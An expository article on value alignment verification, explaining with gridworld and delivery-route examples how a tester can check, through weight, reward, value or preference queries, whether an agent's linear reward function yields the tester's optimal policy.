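# Value alignment verification: testing an AI agent against a human reward function

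## The question and the background it needs

Value alignment verification is the problem of finding out, from a small number of questions, whether a trained AI agent pursues what a particular person wants. That person, or an auditor acting for them, is the tester. The tester does not retrain the agent and may have no way to look inside it. The tester can only ask it questions, such as which of two courses of events it ranks higher, what it would do in some situation, or how much reward it assigns to a state. The tester must then pass or fail the agent. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare the goal to a driver's test, a short exam that the tester writes once and can then give to any agent.

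The worry behind value alignment verification goes back at least to 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who start a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues began from that warning and formally defined value alignment as a problem of training. Brown, Dragan and colleagues later studied how to check alignment, and they say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to define and analyse verification as a problem of its own. The novelty they claim is more in the question than in the tools, since the theorem behind their tests dates from 2000.

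Brown and colleagues also use "alignment" in a far narrower sense than usual. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions, where papers gave one, were "diverse and often shallow". They define alignment as an ongoing process between humans and agents, and it is hard to set a pass mark for a process. Brown and colleagues can set one because they represent a person's values with a reward function, a rule that gives each state of the world a number. Their proofs therefore apply to the person's values only to the extent that the reward function captures them.

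### A grid with six cells

Reward functions are usually defined within a Markov decision process, a model of an agent acting step by step. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) uses one whose states are the six cells of a grid with two rows and three columns. The agent's four actions are up, down, left and right. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In this grid, moves always succeed, except that a move off the edge leaves the agent where it was. The run ends when the agent reaches the top-left cell. The top-middle cell is grey and the other five are white.

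A discount factor, γ, makes later rewards count for less. It is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of its face value and a reward two steps away counts for 0.81. The states, actions, transitions, discount factor and distribution of starting states form the environment. Adding a reward function completes the Markov decision process. Separating the environment from the reward function is useful because the tester and agent face the same environment but may have different reward functions.

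Suppose that every white cell has reward −1 and the grey cell −3. (Brown and Niekum leave these numbers open; any would do for now.) An agent in the top-right corner can go left through the grey cell, or go down and around along the bottom row. Its rule for choosing is its policy, which may involve chance. The return of a run is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

- left through grey: −1 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.81 × 1 = −4.51
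- down and around: −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) = −4.095

So the detour wins, narrowly.

Two functions do most of the work in what follows. The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over chance. For the detour policy, V at the top-right corner is −4.095, Q for "down" is the same number, and Q for "left" is −4.51. A policy is optimal if in every state it takes only actions with the highest Q that any policy could achieve.

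If the grey cell's reward is changed to −2, the short way returns −3.61 and becomes the better choice. An agent with this second reward function behaves differently from the first agent only in the corner, so a tester could not tell the two agents apart by asking about the other five cells.

### Rewards as weighted features

A table with one reward per state is impractical for anything larger than a toy problem. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) considered driving, where it is difficult to write down exactly how a driver trades off the things they care about. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights. In the grid, a white cell has features (1, 0), the grey cell has (0, 1), and the weights above are w = (−1, −3).

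This has a convenient consequence. Write Φ(s, a) for the expected discounted feature counts, meaning how much of each feature the agent will meet, with later encounters discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Then

Q(s, a) = w · Φ(s, a)

From the top-right corner, "down" has counts (4.095, 0) and "left" has (1.81, 0.9). Multiplying by the weights gives back −4.095 and −4.51. The counts depend only on the environment and the policy. What somebody values enters only through w, so a tester can compute the counts once and then ask which weights would favour which action. Here, "down is at least as good as left" becomes

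w · (2.285, −0.9) ≥ 0

or, after division by 0.9, 2.539 × w(white) ≥ w(grey). With white at −1, the detour is worth taking once the grey cell's reward falls below −2.539. A comparison between two courses of action has turned into one linear inequality on the weights, and nearly all the exact tests consist of such inequalities.

The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any function of the state, including the output of a neural network. The requirement that the tester and agent have the same features is more demanding. Brown and colleagues say their biggest assumption is that the reward is linear in shared features.

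### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

An obvious way to check an agent would be to watch it and work out what it is after. Inverse reinforcement learning is the name for this, inferring a reward function from behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A relative of the problem goes back to Kalman, who, according to lecture slides from McGill University (2024), posed "inverse optimal control" in 1964 and solved a one-dimensional case. The version for Markov decision processes comes from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. For a finite set of states, the policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

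(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the list of state rewards, P_π holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and P_a holds those for always taking action a. The part (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the list of state values V, and multiplying it by P_a gives the expected value of the next state after action a. So the condition is that no one-step departure from the policy, in any state, would lead the agent to a better next state on average.

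These are linear inequalities, and they generally leave a region of solutions. For the detour policy in the six-cell grid, Brown and Niekum find that only two matter: 2.539 × w(white) ≥ w(grey), and w(white) ≤ 0. (If white cells gave a positive reward, the agent would do better never to finish.) The weights (−1, −3), (−2, −6), (−1, −100) and (0, 0) all satisfy both. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and offered heuristics for picking one candidate, preferring rewards that separate the observed policy most sharply from other policies. That is reasonable for imitating the behaviour, but an auditor who did the same would be assuming the answer to the question under audit.

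Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate the causes of the ambiguity. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no behaviour can rule it out. Another cause is the choice of units. They prove that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same number to every state's reward, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) on four states give an agent the same incentives. The proof assumes a process that never ends, and the result can fail without that assumption. In the six-cell grid, where the run stops at the top-left cell, adding 2 to both weights turns (−1, −3) into (1, −1), and an agent with the new weights would stay on white cells for ever.

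Amin and Singh regard these ambiguities as superficial. They take more seriously the case where the agent has not been in a situation that would show the difference. Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a spot x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second spot, y, is also rewarding, but less so, and the agent passes through y only when that adds no steps. The agent's behavior in this maze fits both explanations. If the walls are moved so that x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, the agent goes to y. Observing the agent in more environments can therefore remove an ambiguity that further observation in the same maze cannot.

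Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) point out in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that without identifying the reward, we can't tell how well or how safely an agent will perform when it uses the learned reward in other tasks. An agent may do exactly what the tester wants even if its reward numbers differ from the tester's. It may also behave perfectly in one environment but have a reward function that makes it behave badly in the next.

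Some observations narrow the region much more than others. An agent that starts in the middle of the bottom row and walks left and then up to the exit shows that white cells are not rewarding and that grey is no better than white, though the two weights could still be equal. Brown and Niekum note that a single run from the top-right corner, in which the agent takes the detour, yields both inequalities of the full policy. A short test is possible because a few well-chosen situations can provide as much information as many.

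### Four neighbouring problems

Verification is easy to confuse with other work that uses the same mathematics. What separates them is what each has to produce.

Verification only has to produce a yes or a no, while reward learning, such as inverse reinforcement learning, has to produce a reward function. Brown and colleagues prove that verification takes far fewer queries in one idealised setting. A reward learner also tailors its questions to the individual it is studying, while a verifier aims for one set of questions for every agent. The two overlap, though. Some of the tests in the 2021 paper recover the agent's reward weights and then check them, and when the tester cannot write down their own reward function, someone has to learn it first.

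Policy evaluation has to find the return that an agent's policy would earn under the tester's reward function. In the grid, an agent that cuts through the grey cell earns −4.51 from the corner by the tester's weights of (−1, −3). To judge that result, the tester also needs to know that a return of −4.095 was available. The agent is aligned if the gap between these two figures is small enough in every state, so the tester could settle alignment by finding both figures for every state, but this takes a lot of work. Some methods estimate the return without running the agent's policy. Brown and colleagues object that these often need a lot of data, give estimates with high variance, and usually assume direct access to the tester's reward function and to both parties' policies.

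Machine teaching is closer, and it produces a training set. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018) explain it in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* with a learner that must find a threshold between 0 and 1, where everything below is negative and everything above is positive. A learner that receives random labelled examples needs on the order of 1,000 to get within 0.001 of the threshold. One that chooses its own questions needs about 10, since each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who already knows the threshold needs two examples, one just below it and one just above.

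The same two points could also serve as a test, though Zhu and colleagues do not discuss testing. A tester would hide the labels and ask the learner for them. If the learner labels both points correctly, its threshold lies between them. If its threshold is 0.9 and the correct one is 0.3, it fails, and the tester learns only that the threshold is too high. Brown and colleagues describe their own problem as machine testing, in which a tester supplies examples and asks for the answers, whereas a teacher would supply both.

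Teachers and testers also need to know different things. A teacher generally has to know how the learner learns. One point on a line through the origin teaches the slope to a learner that uses ordinary least squares, but a learner that shrinks its estimates towards zero will get the slope wrong unless the teacher exaggerates the label. A tester can ignore how the agent learned but must assume something about how it answers. If the learner has no threshold and labels points arbitrarily, it can get both questions right and everything else wrong. For agents with rewards, the corresponding assumption is that the agent is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal under some reward function of its own.

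A solution to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, is a pair of policies, one for a human and one for a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so the human has reason to teach and the robot to learn. In their example, the two make office supplies. The human first makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48, a human acting alone would make two paperclips. A robot that initially considered every preference equally likely, and assumed the human was simply making the preferred item, would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, giving up 0.04, and the robot understands this as a signal that the two items have similar value,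 it makes 50 of each, worth 50.

Here the human's behaviour is part of the training, and the robot is still learning during the game. A tester meets the agent afterwards, with no guarantee that anyone played the game well or that the agent ever took part in it. Brown and colleagues object that this line of work aims at agents whose values converge on the human's in the long run, and gives the human no way to check whether a particular agent's values have converged.

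## What counts as aligned

Before anyone can test an agent for alignment, they have to decide how much it may get wrong. Brown and colleagues measure this in lost reward. Let V*(s) be the best return that any policy could achieve from state s under the tester's reward function. Let V^π(s) be the return that the agent's policy π achieves from s, again under the tester's reward function. The agent is ε-value aligned in an environment if

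V*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ ε for every state s

Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The definition does not include the agent's own reward function, so an agent that does the right thing for strange reasons still counts as aligned, and an agent that shares the tester's aims may not if it plans badly.

### A delivery agent at three crossings

Suppose a tester wants quick deliveries and dry parcels, with weights of −1 per minute and −5 per puddle. Every delivery comes to one of three crossings, A, B or C, where the agent picks a short route or a dry route, and then the delivery ends. Discounting has no effect because there is only one choice per delivery. The short route always takes 2 minutes and goes through 1 puddle, so the tester values it at −2 − 5 = −7. The dry route has no puddles and takes 5 minutes at A, 9 at B and 10 at C.

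The agent has weights (−1, −7.5). It penalizes time as much as the tester does but penalizes puddles 1.5 times as much, so it values the short route at −9.5.

| Crossing | Dry route, for both | Short route, for tester | Short route, for agent | Tester's choice | Agent's choice | Loss to tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | −7 | −9.5 | dry | dry | 0 |
| B | −9 | −7 | −9.5 | short | dry | 2 |
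| C | −10 | −7 | −9.5 | short | short | 0 |

The agent errs only at B, where it loses 9 − 7 = 2. It is therefore 2-aligned but not exactly aligned.

Each minute lowers the reward by 1, so a loss of 2 is as bad as two wasted minutes. If the tester doubled both weights, the same mistake would lose 4, so we can't interpret a value of ε without knowing the scale of the rewards. A tester can also easily set ε too high. The wrong route loses 2 at A, 2 at B and 3 at C, so with ε = 3 every agent counts as aligned, including one that picks routes at random.

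### The shortest adequate test

A test T is a set of queries from those available to the tester, and Π is the set of policies that the test has to cope with. Brown and colleagues look for the T with the fewest queries such that, for every policy π in Π:

- if π loses more than ε in some state, Pr[π passes T] ≤ δ_fpr
- if π loses at most ε in every state, Pr[π fails T] ≤ δ_fnr

The two δs are the highest acceptable probabilities of a false pass and a false fail. Without the first condition the tester could ask nothing and pass everyone, and without the second they could fail everyone. (In the published formula, one "for every state" governs both lines. Taken literally, the second line would then protect any agent that does well in a single state, such as the delivery agent at A, so the version above is presumably the intended one.)

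Probabilities are needed partly because a policy may be random. If an agent chooses its action at B by coin toss, a single question about B gets the right answer half the time. For exact verification, Brown and colleagues set both ε and δ_fpr to 0, so no misaligned agent may pass, though an aligned one may still fail.

The length of the test depends on Π and on the kinds of question the tester can ask. If Π contains every possible policy, right answers at A and B give no information about C, so the tester has to ask about all three crossings.

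### Judging an agent by its reward function

Suppose the tester learns the agent's reward function, R′, and wants to use it to judge the agent. Requiring R′ to equal the tester's own reward function, R, would be too strict, because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Here, an agent with weights (−2, −10) or (−1, −4) takes the tester's preferred route at every crossing.

A more promising condition is that the tester's policy is also optimal under R′. The reward functions that meet this condition form the policy's consistent reward set. The tester's policy is to go dry at A and short at B and C. If we fix the minute weight at −1, this policy is optimal for puddle weights from −7 to −3, inclusive.

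But the set also contains the all-zero reward, which, like any constant reward, makes every policy optimal. An agent with this reward could take the wrong route at every crossing and still act optimally under it. Banning the all-zero reward does not fix the problem. At a puddle weight of −3, the short route at A has a total reward of −2 − 3 = −5, the same as the dry route, so the agent is indifferent between them. It may go through the puddle, which lowers the tester's total reward by 2. The same thing happens at B when the weight is −7.

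In all these cases R′ has more than one optimal policy, and the tester cannot tell from R′ which of them the agent follows. To be safe, the tester needs all of them to be good. Write OPT(R) for the set of policies that are optimal under R. The condition is

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

A rational agent follows some policy in OPT(R′). If the condition holds, that policy is also in OPT(R), so it earns V* from every state and the loss is zero. If the condition does not hold, some policy in OPT(R′) gives the tester less than V* from some state, but the agent may or may not be following that policy. This is why Brown and colleagues state the condition as an "if" and not an "if and only if". For example, an agent with the all-zero reward is aligned if it happens to take the right routes, though its reward function gives it no reason to prefer them.

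The reward functions that satisfy the condition form the aligned reward set. With the minute weight at −1, the set contains the reward functions whose puddle weight is strictly between −7 and −3. The exact tests check strict linear inequalities of this kind.

Every policy that is optimal for an aligned agent must be optimal for the tester, but the reverse need not hold. At a fourth crossing where the dry route takes 7 minutes, the tester would be indifferent between the routes. An agent with a puddle weight of −6 would always take the dry route there, so OPT(R) contains policies that OPT(R′) does not. If the tester usually takes the short route at this crossing, the tester's policy is not optimal for the agent, but the agent is still aligned. Brown and colleagues describe consistency with the tester's policy as necessary but not sufficient for alignment, but it isn't necessary where the tester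 is indifferent between actions.

### Can a single reward function hold a person's values?

The definition takes for granted that the tester's values fit into one reward function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They start from a person's preferences between histories, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a reward function with discounting can reproduce those preferences if and only if the preferences obey five axioms:

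- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers X to Y still does so after mixing each with the same chance of Z.
- Continuity: if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the gap between their values by a discount factor that depends only on that experience.

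Bowling and colleagues let the discount factor vary from one experience to another. Brown and colleagues use a constant discount factor, so their setting is narrower than the axioms alone allow.

Some ordinary preferences violate independence. Suppose the tester wants fast deliveries at B but wants at most half of them to go through the puddle. "Always dry" respects the limit and "always short" breaks it, so the tester prefers "always dry". Now mix each option with an equal chance of "always dry". The first mixture still averages 9 minutes. The second takes the short route half the time, which is within the limit, and averages 5.5 minutes, so the tester now prefers it. Bowling and colleagues give an example with the same structure.

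The tester's best policy here is to toss a coin, but no reward function makes that the only optimal policy. If either the short route or the dry one has a higher reward, always taking that route is better than tossing a coin. If the rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, and a test based on that reward function would pass an agent that always drives through the puddle. The general reason, according to *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), is that a goal with a constraint may have only a randomised optimum, whereas a scalar reward always has a deterministic one.

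Another objection is that a reward function lets anything be traded for anything else. By the tester's weights, saving six minutes outweighs going through a puddle. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that such objectives let a gain in user satisfaction offset a breach of safety or privacy that should be non-negotiable. A very large penalty partly addresses this. At −1,000 per puddle, the agent avoids the puddle at all three crossings. But no penalty helps someone who cannot rank two goods, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot represent incomparable goals.

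People's choices also violate the axioms in well-documented ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that a goal is distinct from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it, and that their theorem concerns goals that someone can express rationally. This is a good defence of the theorem, but it is less help to a tester, who has to elicit the reward function from an actual person.

One could also use several rewards at once. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) shows that a multidimensional reward can pick out any non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. Bowling and colleagues note that this added expressivity always means giving up at least one of the axioms.

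In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single reward with a large collection of requirements that represent what people want, each with its own loss function, range of situations and threshold. A system does well if it rarely violates a requirement drawn from the collection. Doing better than necessary on one requirement does not make up for failing another. For example, a self-driving car that handles rare hazards badly gains nothing by imitating human drivers more closely on wide roads.

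One way of checking a trained system assumes nothing about rationality, but it requires many examples. Suppose an auditor wants to know how much worse the system does on new requirements than on its training ones, to within 0.1 on a violation score from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. By the formula for the simplest method of this kind, the auditor needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements with ten examples each, and the same number from the training set. A driver's test with only a few questions needs stronger assumptions.

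*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) cites a 2024 impossibility result by Chakraborty and colleagues, which shows that a single scalar reward cannot represent the conflicting preferences of a diverse group. Brown and colleagues define alignment relative to a single tester, so the result doesn't affect their definition. But an auditor who tests on behalf of the public still has to decide whose reward function to use.

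### Every state, including those nobody reaches

The definition covers all states, including those the agent can never reach. For example, if a map includes a crossing on a closed road, an agent with the wrong plan for that crossing is misaligned, even though the mistake will never have any effect. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a less strict standard and compare policies only by their return from the starting state. By that standard, two policies that differ only in an unreachable state are equally good. Bowling and colleagues also treat them as equally good, because both policies produce the same histories.

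The stricter standard is useful when circumstances may change, for example if the road might reopen. A guarantee for every state holds wherever the agent starts, as long as the rest of the environment stays the same. The stricter standard also catches rare errors that barely affect an average. If one delivery in a hundred comes to B, the agent with weights (−1, −7.5) loses only 0.02 per delivery on average, although it gets B wrong every time. A tester who is sure that a state is unreachable can leave it out of the model.

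Even with a guarantee for every state, an agent can still produce a bad outcome, because V is an average over chance. If the agent's route has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, that risk adds only 1 to the expected loss. Some people care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average. Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. With a heavy enough penalty on variance, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. No reward that depends only on the latest step can make that policy uniquely best, but one can if the state records the first number.

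### Optimal or good enough

Exact alignment is a strict standard because an agent fails it for a loss of any size. An alternative is to specify which policies are acceptable. Abel and colleagues study this alternative and find that allowing a tolerance has effects beyond excusing small errors.

Suppose a delivery passes two crossings, each with a dry route and a short route through a puddle, and the tester accepts one puddle but not two. Three policies are acceptable: dry at both crossings, dry then short, and short then dry. For all three to be optimal, the two routes would have to tie at each crossing, and then going short twice would be optimal too. So no reward function makes exactly these three policies optimal. But a reward function can separate them if policies within a tolerance ε of the optimal total reward also count as aligned. If the short route's reward is 1 lower than the dry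 route's at each crossing, the acceptable policies fall at most 1 below the optimum and going short twice falls 2 below, so ε = 1 works.

Some demands cannot be expressed by rewarding single choices and adding up the rewards, even with a tolerance. Suppose the tester wants the agent to use one route of each kind, in either order. The two good policies (dry then short, short then dry) together contain the same four choices as the two bad ones (dry twice, short twice). Both pairs therefore have the same total value, so the good policies cannot both be worth more than the bad ones. Adding memory again solves the problem, here by letting the state record which route the agent took first.

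### What the rationality assumption rules out

Brown and colleagues assume that the agent is rational because this lets a tester infer rewards from behaviour and predict behaviour in new situations from rewards. As they acknowledge, this assumption alone excludes no policy, because every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward. Even if the all-zero reward is ruled out, the assumption excludes no deterministic policy, because any such policy is optimal under a reward that gives +1 for the action it prescribes and −1 for any other (*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, 2022).

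A restriction on the agent's reward function gives the assumption content. In the delivery example, there are eight ways to assign routes to the three crossings. If the agent's reward is a weighted sum of minutes and puddles, with weights that are not both zero, six of these assignments are optimal for some weights. One of them, short at A and dry at B and C, suits an agent rewarded for both long trips and puddles. The remaining two of the eight, dry-short-dry and short-dry-short, are impossible. So an agent that takes the dry route at A and the short route at B must take the short route at C, and the tester need not ask about C. This saving comes from the shared features, and it is only as reliable as the claim that nothing except minutes and puddles affects the agent's reward.

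Other models of the agent change what the tester can infer. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a constant reward no longer explains every behaviour in the maximum-entropy framework, where agents favour better actions but choose with some randomness. But such an agent takes every available action with some probability, so it can never be exactly aligned with a tester who thinks any of those actions wrong, and the tester would have to accept an ε above zero. Whether language models are consistent enough to count as rational in either sense is an empirical question.

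### Expectations in place of a true reward

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, traces misalignment to mis-specified objectives and to gaps in information between people and AI systems. Verification addresses the information gap, since the tester does not know the agent's goals. It treats the tester's reward function as correct by definition, so it cannot detect a mistake in that function.

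Mechergui and Sreedharan define alignment for this case in *Expectation Alignment*. They treat a reward function as a person's attempt to bring about certain behaviour, given what the person believes about the agent and its environment. They describe that behaviour as a set of expectations, each of which constrains how often the agent visits certain states, for example "never" for a forbidden state or "more than zero" for a goal. A policy is expectation-aligned if it meets all of them in the agent's actual environment. A reward function is misspecified if even one of its optimal policies breaks an expectation. The same concern, that some optimal policies may be acceptable and others not, led to the aligned reward set.

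Mechergui and Sreedharan's main example has two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and a person who has them the wrong way round. Any reward function that looks right to this person makes the agent press the wrong switch. They conclude that there may be no single true reward function for an agent to learn. However, the example depends on rewards being assigned to actions. The agent cannot act in the end states, so only pressing a switch can be rewarded. If the person could reward arrival in the safe state, as the state-based rewards of Brown and colleagues allow, the same reward function would be right whichever switch led there.

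A test can still give the wrong result if the tester has wrong beliefs about the environment. Suppose a new road cuts the dry route at B from 9 minutes to 6. A perfectly aligned agent now takes the dry route, for a reward of −6 instead of −7 on the other route, but a tester using the old map marks this choice as an error.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also built an algorithm that uses the person's stated reward function to guess which states might be goals or forbidden, and asks about the doubtful ones. They tested it on five kinds of grid puzzle of up to 12 by 12 cells. It needed between about 1 and 14 questions on average and is guaranteed not to return a policy that breaks an expectation. A simplified version of an earlier method, inverse reward design, broke between about 1 and 6 expectations per puzzle, but it was at a disadvantage because it could not ask questions. The answers came from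 a program that knew the right expectations, not from people, and the algorithm had access to the person's mistaken model of the environment, which a tester would seldom have. Expectations are also either met or broken, with no measure like ε of how serious a violation is.

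## Asking for weights, rewards, values or preferences

A tester who applied the definition of the aligned reward set directly would have to work out every optimal policy of every agent and compare it with their own. Brown and colleagues avoid this with a lemma that replaces the comparison with a list of inequalities on the agent's weights. Roughly, an agent is aligned if its weights give every action that is optimal for the tester a higher value than every action that isn't.

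### Why one-step comparisons are enough

Suppose for now that the tester has exactly one best action in each state. Write a* for that action and π* for the policy of always taking it. Let Φ*(s, a) be the expected discounted feature counts from taking action a in state s and following π* afterwards. If the agent's weights are w′, the tester requires

w′ · (Φ*(s, a*) − Φ*(s, b)) > 0

for every state s and every action b other than a*. The proof that this makes a rational agent aligned has four steps.

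1. The product w′ · Φ*(s, a) is the return, under the agent's reward function, of taking a once and then doing what the tester would do. So the inequality means that the agent loses something, in its own terms, by departing from the tester's policy once.
2. Departing more often doesn't help. Take a policy that departs from π* several times. After the last departure the run follows π*, so the inequality applies and undoing that departure raises the return. The departure before it is now the last one, and the same argument removes it too. If a policy never stops departing, discounting makes everything after a late enough step almost worthless, so ignoring the later departures changes almost nothing. No policy therefore does better than π* under the agent's weights.
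3. Because the inequalities are strict, a policy that takes some other action in a state earns less than π* from that state. So π* is the agent's only optimal policy.
4. A rational agent takes only optimal actions, so it follows π*. It then earns the tester's best possible return from every state, and the loss is zero.

Ng and Russell's condition for a policy to be optimal uses the same one-step comparisons, but with ≥ where the lemma has >. The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward and the other reward functions that leave an agent indifferent between a right action and a wrong one.

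### One matrix for every agent

Each difference Φ*(s, a*) − Φ*(s, b) is a list of k numbers, one per feature. The tester can stack these lists as the rows of a matrix Δ and write the whole test as

Δw′ > 0

meaning that every entry of the product has to be positive. The weights that satisfy this form the aligned reward polytope.

To build the matrix, the tester first solves their own planning problem to find π*. The feature counts then follow from a recursion that Brown and Niekum also use:

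Φ*(s, a) = φ(s) + γ · E[Φ*(s′, a*)]

where s′ is the next state and a* is the tester's action there. In the six-cell grid, the exit has counts (1, 0). Going left from the grey cell therefore has counts (0, 1) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 1), and going left from the top-right corner has (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.9, 1) = (1.81, 0.9). The agent's weights appear nowhere in this calculation. A tester who has the matrix can check a thousand agents with a thousand multiplications, and doesn't need to solve a planning problem for any of them.

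The delivery agent's environment gives one row per crossing. Let w₁ be the weight on a minute and w₂ the weight on a puddle. The tester goes dry at A, where the dry route has counts (5, 0) and the short one (2, 1), and takes the short route at B and C:

- A: (5, 0) − (2, 1) = (3, −1), so 3w₁ − w₂ > 0
- B: (2, 1) − (9, 0) = (−7, 1), so −7w₁ + w₂ > 0
- C: (2, 1) − (10, 0) = (−8, 1), so −8w₁ + w₂ > 0

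Adding the first two inequalities gives −4w₁ > 0, so the agent must dislike wasted minutes. Avoiding a puddle must then be worth more than 3 minutes (from A) and less than 7 (from B). C requires it to be worth less than 8 minutes, which B already implies.

That is easy to see with two features and three rows, but a larger problem calls for a procedure such as linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. The tester removes one row and looks for weights that make its product as small as possible while satisfying the other rows. Without C, the tester minimises −8w₁ + w₂ subject to 3w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 and −7w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0. The minimum is 0, so no agent that satisfies A and B can violate C. Row C is a quarter of row A plus one and a quarter times row B, so if both of those products are positive, C's is too. Without B, the weights (−1, −7.5) satisfy A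 and C but give −0.5 on B, so the tester has to keep B. The tester leaves discarded rows out of later checks, because otherwise two identical rows could each make the other look unnecessary and the tester would discard both.

Removing redundant rows can shorten the list considerably. In the six-cell grid, the agent moves from five cells and has three inferior actions in each, which makes 15 rows, but only two are needed. *A Comparative Study of Redundant Constraints Identification Methods in Linear Programming Problems* (Paulraj and Sumathi, 2010) compares ways of finding redundant rows, and Brown and Niekum cite it for this step.

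Here is how three agents do on the two rows that remain in the delivery example:

| Agent's weights | A: 3w₁ − w₂ | B: −7w₁ + w₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −10) | 4 | 4 | pass |
| (−1, −7.5) | 4.5 | −0.5 | fail |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | fail |

The second agent's negative entry is for B, the crossing where it picks the wrong route. The third agent fails because the test requires entries greater than zero, and zero doesn't qualify. This is a false fail if the agent picks the right routes anyway.

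### Asking for numbers

To use the matrix, a tester needs the agent's weights, or at least the sign of each row's product with them. Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can run the exact test with four kinds of query if the agent is rational and its reward is linear in the tester's features.

The simplest approach is to ask the agent for its weights, which works only if it stores its values as a list of weights and can report them. This takes one query, however many states the environment has. "One query" is a little generous, since the answer contains k numbers, but the example shows that the difficulty lies in getting the right information about the agent's values, because checking that information is trivial.

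If the agent can only report how much reward it assigns to a state, the tester can work out its weights by asking about a few states. Each answer gives one linear equation, R′(s) = w′ · φ(s), and k independent equations determine k weights. Suppose the delivery agent assigns −2 to a dry minute, with features (1, 0), and −12 to a minute that includes a puddle, with features (1, 1). Then w₁ = −2 and w₁ + w₂ = −12, so w₂ = −10. These are the weights of the first agent in the table.

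Sometimes fewer than k samples are enough. If every state has as many patches of mud as puddles, the tester can't learn the weights on mud and puddles separately by asking about real states. But the agent's decisions in that environment depend only on the sum of the two weights, so the tester needs only the sum. The number of samples needed is the number of independent directions in the features, which is at most k.

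Other agents can report only values, meaning how much return they expect from a state or from an action. The tester can get the reward out of these by rearranging the definition of the action value:

R′(s) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Finding one reward takes one query for Q(s, a) and one for V at each possible next state. If there are at most d such states, each reward takes at most d + 1 queries. The tester needs k rewards, so the total is at most k(d + 1) queries. The tester also needs to know the transition probabilities to average V over the next states.

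In the six-cell grid, moves always succeed, so d = 1, and with two features the limit is four queries. Suppose the agent's weights are (−1, −3). It reports that going left from the grey cell is worth −3.9 and that the exit is worth −1. The grey cell's reward is then −3.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = −3. The run ends at the exit, so the exit's value equals its reward, and because the exit is white, the white weight is −1. Two queries are therefore enough to find both weights. If each action could lead to any of 50 states and the reward had ten features, the limit would be 510.

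The tests that ask for rewards or values first recover the agent's whole reward function, or at least all of it that can affect a decision, and then check it. This makes verification somewhat less distinct from reward learning, since a reward learner with the same access would ask the same questions and finish with the same weights. The tests need few questions because the agent reports its rewards or values directly, whereas inverse reinforcement learning has to infer them from behaviour.

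A tester could use the agent's action values without learning the reward. If the tester approves of all the agent's highest-valued actions in a state, the agent is fine in that state. But the tester would have to ask about every state, and the shared features would not reduce the number of questions.

### Asking for preferences

The fourth kind of query shows the agent two trajectories and asks which it prefers. Write Φ(τ) for the discounted feature counts along a trajectory τ. An agent that prefers τ₁ to τ₂ reveals that

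w′ · (Φ(τ₁) − Φ(τ₂)) > 0

A preference between two trajectories has the same form as a row of the matrix. If the trajectories differ in exactly the way a row requires, the answer shows whether the agent satisfies that row, and the tester never learns the agent's weights.

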